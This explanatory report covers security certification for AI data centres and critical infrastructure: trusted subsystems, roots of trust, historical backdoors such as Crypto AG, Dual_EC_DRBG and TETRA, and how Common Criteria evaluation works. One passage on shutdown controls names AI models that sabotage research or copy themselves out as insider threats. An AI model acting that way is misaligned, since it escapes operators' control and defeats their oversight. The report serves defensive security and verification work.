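# Certifying Secure Communications and Computing Hardware for AI and Critical Infrastructure

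## Which parts of an AI system need to be trusted

In security certification, a laboratory examines a product against written requirements, and an official body then states that it passed. Bank cards, passport chips and government encryption devices all go through some version of this process. Most existing schemes help buyers, such as banks and ministries, decide whether they can rely on a supplier's product. Rival states that agree on limits for their artificial intelligence (AI) systems would face a harder problem, because each would have to rely on chips, software and communication lines in the other's territory, and each would have a motive to cheat. A similar difficulty arises when a country's power grid or telephone network contains components from a state it distrusts.

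Nobody can examine everything in a modern data centre, so it helps to know which parts matter most. A critical subsystem is a part of a larger system whose failure or subversion defeats the control or secrecy of the whole. A single AI chip is usually not critical. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, reports that hardware in the largest sites fails daily, sometimes hourly. Such a failure can halt a training run of several weeks, which is expensive, but the operator still controls the model and its secrets stay secret. A stolen decryption key, by contrast, can expose those secrets.

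### Six critical subsystems in one data centre

Suppose a data centre has 20,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The company that owns the site, the operator, stores the weights of its best model there, two terabytes of numbers learned in training. The operator's government has an agreement with a rival state that no powerful new model goes into wide use before it has passed agreed safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules of this kind. Inspectors from the rival state, the verifier, visit the site and leave measuring equipment behind.

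The weights are stored on disk in encrypted form, and a key store holds the key, which is perhaps 32 bytes long. An attacker who copies the encrypted file also needs the key to get the model. RAND (2024) lists only two other things the thief would need, computing power and the model's architecture, and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft for sites that must withstand top state agencies, would put a key store inside each accelerator, out of reach of the server around it. That store would also protect the chip's identity key, which a thief could use to pass off another machine as the genuine chip.

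Outside requests reach the model through a network gateway, which checks users, routes their requests and limits how much they can send. Someone who controls it can read customers' prompts and the model's answers, and can open a way out for the weights. Against theft of the weights, Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that physically caps outbound traffic. The draft leaves the level open, so suppose the cap is one megabit per second. Two terabytes then take about 185 days to leave the building. If an attacker can reset the cap to ten gigabits per second, they leave in 27 minutes. (The method assumes that the weights are far bigger than anything the site legitimately sends out.)

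The activity logs record who ran which code on which chips, and when. A thief who can edit them can erase the traces of the theft. The operator may also have a motive to edit them, because under the agreement the logs are evidence that no undeclared training took place. The operator also has the easiest access to them.

Update signing is a critical subsystem that may be outside the building. Accelerators run firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, and their manufacturer issues updates to it. Under the draft standard, an accelerator accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. An attacker who obtains the signing key can send malicious firmware to all 20,000 chips as a routine update. Firmware implements the memory protection and encryption that everything else depends on, and Guo and Tomlinson point out that tampering with it can survive reinstalling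 the operating system and even replacing the disk.

Shutdown relies on each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which administrators can cut the power, change start-up settings and load firmware, whatever the main operating system is doing. An attacker who takes over these controllers can shut down the site or, perhaps worse, disable the off switch so that the operator cannot stop a hijacked or misbehaving model. The attacker could also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to this threat.

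The last part that needs to be trusted is the link that carries the inspectors' reports home. An eavesdropper on it learns what the operator is doing, which the operator will not accept. An attacker who can alter the traffic can make a violation look like compliance. For links between a company's own sites, the draft standard requires traffic to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but it lists as an open question whether any long-distance connection can withstand attack by a state.

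### Hashes, signatures and the place where checking stops

A hash function turns a file of any size into an output of fixed length. Under SHA-256, the word "hello" gives 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. NIST expects that nobody can feasibly find an input that matches a chosen output of an approved hash function, or two inputs with the same output. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an operator who rewrites Tuesday's entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's entry. The operator could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the inspectors must keep their own copy of the latest one. The chain does not protect against entries that were false when the operator wrote them, or against work that the operator never logged.

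A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The signer publishes a public key, keeps the matching private key secret, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the message's hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature shows that the claimed signatory signed the message and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party. A verifier could therefore show other governments a reading signed by the operator's own equipment. But a valid signature does not show that the contents are harmless, because a manufacturer can sign malicious firmware, willingly or under orders.

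The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST defines it more formally as the totality of mechanisms that enforce a security policy. Its contents depend on the claim. For "no outsider can read the weights", the base at the imagined site includes the accelerators, their firmware and the key store, but not the program that prints the staff rota, provided that program runs elsewhere. Designers try to keep the base small because the claim can fail at any part of it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators currently depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, which makes that processor part of the base. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, keeps the main processor out of the base.

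When the imagined accelerator starts, a small piece of code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the firmware, the firmware checks the next layer of software, and so on. Nothing checks the first piece of code, which is the root of trust. One of the definitions under NIST's *roots of trust* describes it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT, an Estonian security glossary, defines it more strictly in its *root of trust* entry, following an international standard, as a component that must always behave as expected because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. Such a component is hard to certify, because all the other checks depend on it and no check from inside the system can test it.

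### Mistakes, backdoors and what an outsider can know

If a defect in the key store's random number generator limits it to about four billion different keys, an ordinary computer can try them all in less than a day. An engineer may have made a mistake, or somebody may have planted the defect, and the circuit could look the same either way.

Whether a product contains mistakes is a separate question from whether it contains deliberate backdoors, and RAND lists code vulnerabilities and intentional backdoors as separate routes of attack. A laboratory that looks for known kinds of error has a fair chance of finding an honest mistake, and an honest maker will then repair it. The author of a backdoor knows which tests to expect, can design the backdoor to pass them, and may be the one who writes the repair if the laboratory finds it. The absence of known bugs is therefore weak evidence that a product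 has no backdoor, and even a product without one almost certainly contains bugs.

The operator may have good reason to believe the key store is clean, having designed it and watched its manufacture, but the verifier cannot rely on the operator's confidence. Even if the operator handed over the design files, someone would still have to show that the chip on the board matches them, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes them less secure.

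The problem also exists within a single country. The draft standard would let a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### The attackers

How much this matters depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, uses the same classes.

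| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
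| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state support | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The budgets also understate what states can do, because an agency that already owns the tools and access pays little extra to reuse them. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what the lower classes could achieve, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Most known examples come from attacks that somebody eventually discovered, so the estimates for the top classes may well be too low.

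Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attacker classes, OC1 to OC5. The definitions are more cautious at the top levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to thwart most OC5 operations. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated poisoning software components as feasible for nearly all attackers. They rated compromising hardware as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack physical access and manufacturing contacts. Hidden changes to chips are therefore mainly a concern with well-resourced attackers.

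AI laboratories do not appear to be ready for SL5. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that twelve companies' policies all include security for model weights, but these commitments don't show that the security is in place. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. That is one commentator's estimate, but it is consistent with the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which says current best practice falls short of SL5. The task force, which produced the draft SL5 standard, wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

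Official standards are at an early stage. The agenda of a July 2026 NIST workshop included RAND's SL3 standard and the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026), and that same month Guo and Tomlinson wrote that AI data centres lacked established security standards. RAND's classes may also be going out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, a $10,000 operation will achieve more than it did when RAND drew up the scale.

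### One device, two judgements

Suppose the operator installs a device, made by a reputable domestic firm, that records what the accelerators do and signs each record. The operator's engineers attack it over the network for a month and fail to compromise it. The operator is justifiably satisfied.

For the verifier, the device's maker is subject to the laws of the state under inspection. The maker holds the signing key for updates, so it could send this one site a version that leaves certain jobs out of the record, and the device would accept it. The device also spends years in a building the operator controls. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks. A buyer who keeps the hardware in its own locked hall may tolerate that gap, but the verifier's main concern is physical tampering by the operator, which may be an OC5 attacker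 if a government backs it. A high RAND security level would not help, since those levels measure how well an organisation is protected against theft, not whether it is honest.

If the verifier's own state builds the device, the operator has the trust problem instead, because a foreign device whose workings it cannot confirm would be connected beside its most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. They also discuss separate devices that both sides vet, though much of that equipment does not exist yet.

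A verifier in this position can ask for an evaluation, in which a laboratory that both states accept examines the device and a certification scheme certifies that version of it. It can also rely on attestation, in which the device sends a signed message reporting its identity and the software it is running. Attestation is only as trustworthy as the root of trust underneath it. Alternatively, the two states can rearrange the site so that fewer parts have to be trusted. If each state supplies one of the two encryptors on the inspectors' link, an eavesdropper has to defeat both, and neither state depends on the other's encryptor to keep the readings secret. The sensors that take the readings and the computer that receives them would still need to be trusted.

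## How trusted communications systems have been compromised

For decades, many governments that could not build their own encryption devices bought them from Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND. Its location in a neutral country made it look like a sensible choice. The failures in other trusted systems were in a published standard, in ciphers that almost nobody could inspect, in a wiretap channel required by law, and in an app that officials used because it kept records. An independent evaluation could have caught some of these failures, but probably not all.

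### The maker: Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, the CIA and West Germany's BND each owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994. Much of the rest of the account comes from a secret CIA history that the Washington Post obtained. The Daily Herald reprinted the Post's 2020 investigation as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*.

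Crypto AG's customers trusted its machines to scramble text with a stream of characters that nobody could predict. In the 1960s an analyst at the NSA, the US code-breaking agency, saw that an electronic circuit could appear to produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to exploit. The NSA then wrote the cipher for Crypto AG's first machine of this type, as Crypto Museum's *H-460* describes. The company made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. At times, including in the 1980s, messages encrypted on its machines made up roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded.

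The CIA and West German intelligence, which secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, required that the deliberate flaws in its ciphers be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, easy to pass off as mistakes. When Argentina suspected after the 1982 Falklands War that its machines had been compromised, the company's scientific adviser, whom the agencies had recruited, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the company's equipment.

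In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research told Swiss police that the company deliberately weakened its export machines. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes the government's attempt to check the claim. Swiss army signals specialists did not obtain a suspect machine from a neighbouring state until 1982. A year later, they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user manual. Two of the company's engineers got further because they had the designs. After testing one model, they were convinced that they could break it with 100 characters of known text.

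Evaluators could have found the weakness if they had the full design and the skill to break ciphers. Even then, their result would have covered only the version they examined, and the customer might have received the other version. The Swiss government's own machines were secure, which the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation attributes partly to the state's ability to check devices and influence their design. It concluded that Switzerland can get secure encryption only from domestic suppliers. That conclusion is of little help to two rivals that need to share a device.

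Swiss neutrality didn't protect the customers either. From 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence knew who owned the firm and used its weak ciphers to read other countries' messages, but it told the police that it had no evidence of foreign control. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they were suspicious of the firm's Western ties.

### The standard: Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper

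Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so devices contain a random number generator, which expands a small secret value, the state, into a long stream of numbers. Dual_EC_DRBG was a generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working back to the number is infeasible. If s is the current state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, then:

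- output = x(sQ), without its first 2 bytes
- next state = x(sP)

Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then d × sQ = sP. The output contains 30 of the 32 bytes of x(sQ), so this attacker can try all 65,536 values of the missing two bytes and multiply each resulting point by d to find the next state, which determines every later output. To anyone without d, the output looks random. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2013, after the New York Times reported on leaked documents that strongly implied the NSA had built in the weakness.

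By then the generator was in firewalls made by the US company Juniper Networks, which many organisations, including the US government, used for encrypted connections between sites. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from dozens of firmware versions. Juniper had two safeguards. It used its own Q, though it never explained the choice, and it said that the output only fed a second, older generator. But the second generator never ran, because the code that refilled it also set a shared loop counter to 32, and the loop that should have called it stopped at 31. The firewall therefore sent out the first generator's raw output. The same release, in 2008, also increased the length of a random number that the firewall sends when setting up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes the attack needs.

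In 2012 an intruder altered Juniper's source code and replaced Q. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt traffic through firewalls running Juniper's official releases, until Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues showed that the attack works in practice by putting their own Q into a real firewall and decrypting connections to it. It is still unknown whether anybody knew the d for Juniper's original Q.

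A laboratory evaluated this product against the US government standard for cryptographic modules and missed that the older generator never ran. A careful reading of the code could have caught this, though several experienced researchers who expected a bug there also overlooked it at first. Testing the output could not have revealed the swapped Q, and the intruder had also changed the expected answer in the firewall's self-test. A certification scheme could instead require the maker to show how it derived Q, for instance from the hash of a public phrase, and then check that every release uses the approved value. People also cite the case in the debate over lawful access, because the intruder in effect took over an existing backdoor by changing its key.

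### The secrecy: TETRA

TETRA is a radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and power companies use in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published it in 1995 but disclosed its four ciphers only to those who signed a non-disclosure agreement. Buyers of radios with the TEA1 cipher believed they were getting an 80-bit key.

Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, of the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers used in the TETRA radio standard from a Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (2023) was the first in-depth public analysis of the system. One of the ciphers, TEA1, contains a step whose only effect is to cut the key from 80 bits to 32. A laptop can try every 32-bit key in about a minute, but at that speed trying every 80-bit key would take some 500 million years. Operators of electrical substations send commands over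 TETRA, so an attacker with the key might be able to open circuit breakers. A separate flaw, in how the radios use the network's time signal, affects every TETRA network regardless of cipher.

In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, would not call the cipher's short key a backdoor. He said a stronger cipher could not have been exported. The committee learned of the short key only when it received the finished cipher from a group of cryptographers, some of whom worked for governments. Manufacturers knew about it, but customers generally did not.

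A competent cryptographer with the design would have noticed the step almost at once, and the Dutch team, which first had to extract the design, needed less than a year. When the researchers found an odd component in another of the ciphers, TEA3, Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers about it. They called it harmless, though they might have said so even if it were not. Gregor Leander, an academic cryptographer in Bochum, also found no way to exploit it, and his finding is better evidence because he had no obvious stake in the answer. ETSI has since published the ciphers, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

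In 2023 Midnight Blue advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer for which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Two years later the firm found flaws in that layer too, as Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reported. In a Sepura radio, the layer used a standard 128-bit cipher whose key had apparently been deliberately shortened to 56 bits, according to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*. If a laptop could test these keys as fast as it tests TEA1 keys, trying all of them would take about 32 years, or 12 days with a thousand laptops. The short key probably affects only some customers. A second flaw, which lets an attacker inject false messages, affects everyone who uses the scheme, according to Kim Zetter's WIRED article *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. Non-disclosure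 agreements had kept outsiders from checking this layer as well.

### The access channel: Salt Typhoon

Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can listen to calls. In late 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine US telecoms companies. The hackers took call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. In one case they took over an administrator's account that controlled more than 100,000 routers.

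Customers trusted the operators, who trusted their own administrators' accounts. Evaluating the equipment would probably have made little difference. An August 2025 advisory from US and allied agencies lists router and firewall flaws that were already publicly known, so operators could have fixed many of them with existing updates. The wiretap function appears to have worked as specified, so a laboratory testing it against its specification would have passed it. An inspection of the live network might have found the unpatched routers and the account with excessive privileges.

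### The operator: TeleMessage

After these intrusions, US officials advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, and named Signal as an example. Signal can delete messages automatically, but federal law requires officials to keep records. TeleMessage, a company founded in Israel and owned by the US firm Smarsh, sold a modified Signal app that sent a copy of each message to an archive. In spring 2025, a photographer photographed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using the app at a cabinet meeting.

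Days later a hacker told the news site 404 Media that breaking in had taken 15 to 20 minutes. Anyone on the internet could open a debugging page on TeleMessage's archive server and get a snapshot of the server's memory, which contained usernames, passwords and readable messages. TeleMessage had advertised end-to-end encryption to the customer's archive, but its own server had access to the unencrypted text. Reuters found more than 60 government users in the leaked data, and Smarsh suspended the service.

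The operators, government offices that needed records and the company that kept them, had added a copy of the messages outside the protection of Signal's encryption, which did not itself fail. A routine security test would have found the open page, and reading the source code would have shown that the server handled plain text. A certificate for the original Signal app would not have helped, since the officials were using a different program.

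### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union had every reason to suspect each other's equipment when they agreed on a direct link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. They used teleprinters, machines that type messages sent over a wire, and one-time tapes, paper tapes punched with random characters. For a message from Washington the procedure worked as follows:

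1. American technicians made two identical tapes. They kept one, and the US embassy in Moscow delivered the other to the Soviet terminal. The Soviet Union did the same through its embassy in Washington for messages going the other way.
2. The operator typed the message, in English. A teleprinter represents each letter as five bits, so that A is 11000.
3. A device called a mixer compared each letter with the next character on the tape and sent a 1 wherever the bits differed. With the tape character 01101, A became 10101, which is the code for Y.
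4. The result travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.
5. In Moscow a mixer combined 10101 with the same tape character and got back 11000. The operators never used a piece of tape twice.

An eavesdropper who intercepts an encrypted letter learns nothing about the original, however much computing power they have, because a random tape makes every original letter equally likely. This protection depends on the tapes being truly random and on nobody copying them in transit. On the Washington–Moscow hotline, each government made and delivered the tapes for its own messages. The mixers were a Norwegian commercial model, the ETCRRM II, so neither side had to show the other its secret cipher machines. Norway belonged to NATO, but a Soviet engineer could check a mixer's arithmetic by hand with a short test tape.

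The two governments also had an easier problem than an inspected AI data centre would have. Each was supposed to read everything the other sent, so a compromised mixer, unlike a compromised device installed beside model weights, could leak little beyond the messages themselves. However, a one-time tape does not reveal tampering. Someone with access to the cable who knows that a certain letter is A can change bits to turn it into any other letter. A link that carries evidence would therefore need signatures or a comparable check on each message.

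Supplying keys is less of an obstacle than it was. A link running at one megabit per second all year would use about four terabytes of random data, which fits on one disk that a courier can carry. A 1984 agreement put the hotline's random data on floppy disks and added fax machines.

### Crisis channels today

The Washington–Moscow link still exists, and in 2024 Russia said that its emergency lines with the United States and NATO remained in place. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes daily exchanges between US and Russian risk reduction centres, which pass on notices of events such as missile tests. The daily traffic lets both sides know that the line works. New START, a treaty that required many of those notices, expired in February 2026.

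Recent failures have come mostly from how governments used the lines. American and Russian forces in Syria had a line for avoiding clashes, and according to Steins, Russia began to use it for vague threats. Before one attack, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, and the Americans replied that they were staying. Russia misread the reply and attacked, suffering dozens of casualties. China did not respond to US calls after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, and it has argued that better crisis communication should wait until wider security conditions improve. Steins also worries about convincing fake audio and video of leaders, and proposes fingerprint, iris or voice checks on crisis devices.

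By the end of 2025, the US and China had announced no communication line dedicated to AI. A warning about a stolen or malfunctioning model would have had to go through diplomats or the existing leaders' and defence telephone links. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later their defence ministers agreed to set up military channels for defusing incidents, but the agreement did not specifically cover AI.

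## How a product is certified and who accepts the certificate

Suppose the maker of the imagined data centre's network gateway wants it certified. In most of the world, the maker would use the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, counted 5,394 products that had been certified by November 2023, most at a cost of hundreds of thousands of euros each. Makers pay because some customers require certification. The US government, for example, requires it for many products used in its national security systems.

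### From the maker's claims to a certificate

The maker first writes a security target, a document that states what the product does for security and which parts of it the laboratory should examine. The standard calls those parts the target of evaluation. The laboratory assumes that everything outside them works properly. For example, the gateway's maker might include the firmware, the administration page and the encrypted connections, but leave out the company directory that holds users' passwords because another firm supplies it. The evaluators would then assume that the directory identifies people correctly.

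The maker can adopt a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one category of product, instead of writing its own. ND iTC (2025), a working group of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics, maintains the profile for network devices and the tests that go with it. The requirements include encrypted administration, signed updates and local storage of audit records. None of them covers a cap on outbound traffic, the feature that protects the model weights at this site.

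The maker also submits evidence, including a description of every security interface, records showing that the tested firmware is the version named in the application, and instructions for setting up the device. Deeper evaluations also require design documents and source code.

The best account of what happens next is *SoK* (Patel, 2026), by a former evaluator at a US-accredited laboratory. The evaluator unpacks the device and follows the maker's instructions until it reaches the evaluated configuration, the exact settings that the certificate will cover. Most of the remaining work is trying things the device should refuse. For example, the evaluator presents the gateway with a chain of digital certificates in which one link is invalid, then offers it one encryption method at a time and records which it accepts. The evaluator also changes a setting, reboots and checks whether the change survived.

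The evaluator then analyzes the gateway's vulnerabilities. In evaluations against a US profile, this means searching public sources for known flaws in the gateway and its components and testing those that might apply. The assumed attacker has "basic attack potential", meaning limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. In RAND's terms that is probably an OC1 or OC2 attacker, whereas OC4 and OC5 attackers would target the weights of a leading model.

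The laboratory reports its verdicts in an evaluation technical report and sends it to the national scheme, the official body that issues certificates. The scheme's staff check the verdicts against the evidence and can send the work back. If they are satisfied, they issue the certificate, which must come with a certification report and the security target, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*. Both of these documents are public, but the evaluation technical report, the document that would show a foreign government how thorough the laboratory's evaluation was, is not.

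### What the certificate covers

A certificate is the scheme's statement that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the common methodology, and that the scheme reviewed the work. It does not cover features outside the evaluation boundary, other configurations or later versions, and it does not guarantee that the product is free of vulnerabilities. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page tells buyers that a certificate is not an endorsement or a warranty.

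The gateway's certificate does not cover the traffic cap or the password directory. If an administrator turns on an old encryption method, even for one customer, the certificate no longer applies to that gateway, though nothing visible changes.

It also gives very little assurance against a backdoor, because the tests are public and an evaluator working to the network device profile never sees the source code. Deeper evaluations make a backdoor harder to hide, but the evaluators still look mainly for flaws in what the maker has described.

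### Seven levels, and the American departure from them

Outside the United States, schemes commonly grade an evaluation by Evaluation Assurance Level, from 1 to 7. Each higher level requires more evidence from the maker and more work from the laboratory.

| Level | Official name | What it adds | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Tests against a description of the product's interfaces | Basic |
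| 2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design, and a check of the maker's own tests | Basic |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller testing, and security controls where the product is developed | Basic |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The detailed design, and source code that evaluators sample | Enhanced basic |
| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design written in a structured notation | Moderate |
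| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of the security rules, and all source code traced to the design | High |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification of the product's interfaces and high-level design | High |

A plus sign, as in "EAL4+", means the maker added one or more requirements from outside the level. The number indicates how deeply the product was examined, so a level 4 certificate that covers very few functions may be less useful to a buyer than a level 2 certificate that covers the functions the buyer needs.

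High levels are practical mainly for small products. In Janovsky and colleagues' data, about 97 percent of smartcards had level 4 or higher, and smartcards made up 72 percent of all current certificates in that range. Smartcards also suit composite evaluation, in which one laboratory certifies the chip and another reuses that result when it examines the software on top. The German and Dutch schemes call for the oldest certificate in such a stack to be re-examined every 18 months. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* shows 712 current certificates for smartcards and related chips but only seven for key management systems, though a key store may appear under another heading.

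The US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), no longer uses the levels. It requires exact conformance, meaning that the security target must include every requirement in the protection profile and no others. Every certified router has therefore passed the same tests, so buyers can compare them, and a maker cannot write itself an easy security target. But a US certificate could not cover the gateway's traffic cap unless the working group first wrote a requirement for it. Under the older approach, the maker could add the cap to its own security target and ask a laboratory to examine it at level 4.

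The difference also affects trade. The German-Swedish testing company atsec has completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes. Its *One Year of EUCC* reports that 52 of the evaluated products, about one in five, reached NIAP's list of approved products, though some makers presumably never applied.

### What goes wrong inside an evaluation

Patel's October 2026 paper sorts the recurring failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes. It draws on public records and on one person's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure happens. Still, several mechanisms are specific enough to check against published documents.

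Problems often start with where the maker draws the boundary of the evaluation. If the boundary is too wide, the maker promises evidence for components it did not build, such as a bundled software library, and the evaluation stalls because nobody can produce the documents. A boundary that is too narrow gets through more easily, but the certificate then leaves out what customers rely on. The maker can also assign security functions to the environment one at a time, as the gateway's maker did with its password directory. Each decision may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. Certifiers sometimes object, and the revision history of one Canadian security target from 2015 records that the maker widened the boundary in response to their comments.

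Makers also copy claims from older products or write them from specification sheets. In Patel's example, a security target lists twelve encryption methods but the device supports only nine. The laboratory's tests are good at catching this kind of error because they compare the document with the device's network traffic. Correcting it causes delay, since the maker has to amend the security target and the reviewers have to look at it again.

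Random number generation is harder to evaluate. The gateway's keys are only as unpredictable as the physical noise source in one of its chips, so the profile requires a description of the source and an estimate of its unpredictability calculated from raw output. The noise source is often part of a design licensed from another company, which will not document it. The shipped firmware may have no way to export the raw data, and the analysis can need more data than the device can store. Evaluators have written scripts that move the output off the device piece by piece. On a rented virtual machine, the party under evaluation may be unable to find out where the randomness comes from. Weak evidence about randomness is a concern because attackers got into Juniper's firewalls through a random number generator.

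Some tests are weaker than they look on paper, though the certificate records each one simply as a pass. A successful connection leaves a clear record, but when a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted channel, the recording shows only that the connection closed, and the reader has to trust the evaluator's notes for the reason. Testing the gateway as a server is easy because the evaluator controls the other end, but testing it as a client, when it starts the connection, may require copying test tools onto the device. To test how the gateway handles a failing noise source, the laboratory may need a special build from the maker, which differs slightly from the product customers receive. The tests also check requirements one at a time, so they can miss a flaw that appears only when two features interact.

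A certificate covers a specific version and configuration of a product, and both can change after certification. When the maker releases a security patch, the operator must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known vulnerability. Schemes have a procedure for extending a certificate to minor updates, but it takes far longer than attackers need to exploit the vulnerability. Administrators also make small exceptions to the settings and forget them, and many never find the separate supplement that describes the certified configuration. No one is responsible for noticing when a product in use no longer matches its certificate.

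Patel thinks makers could prevent seven of the nine classes, each with a different remedy. For example, a maker can avoid false claims by running the published tests before the laboratory does, and avoid a stalled evaluation by drawing the boundary only around components for which someone can supply the evidence. The other two classes, shallow vulnerability analysis and drift, come from the way the Common Criteria works. The most useful remedy in the paper is probably a command that makes a device report whether it is still in its certified configuration. This would be an improvement for an operator, but a verifier in another state would also need a reason to believe the report.

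### The cryptographic module

The part of the gateway that performs the encryption usually needs a separate approval. In the United States and Canada this is validation against FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules that replaced the one Juniper's firewall passed. An accredited laboratory tests the module, which may be a chip or a software library, and reviewers from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security check the laboratory's report. Level 1, the lowest of four levels, requires approved algorithms and correct self-tests. Higher levels add progressively more physical protection, and a level 4 module must respond to tampering from any direction.

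A separate NIST programme tests whether each algorithm produces correct results, and NIAP will not certify the gateway without a NIST certificate for every algorithm that its security target claims and NIST can test. Some makers have certificates that do not match the gateway. A certificate may cover the library but not the key length that the gateway uses, or the library may have been tested on a different processor. The laboratory cannot waive the requirement, so the evaluation stops until the maker obtains the right certificate.

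Long waits for certificates have been a persistent complaint. In 2024 and 2025, makers could easily wait more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory submitted a module. NIST responded with interim validations, which rely more on the laboratory's own report. Under NIST's transition plan, certificates issued under the older FIPS 140-2 were to move to a historical list in September 2026, which gave makers another reason to submit modules.

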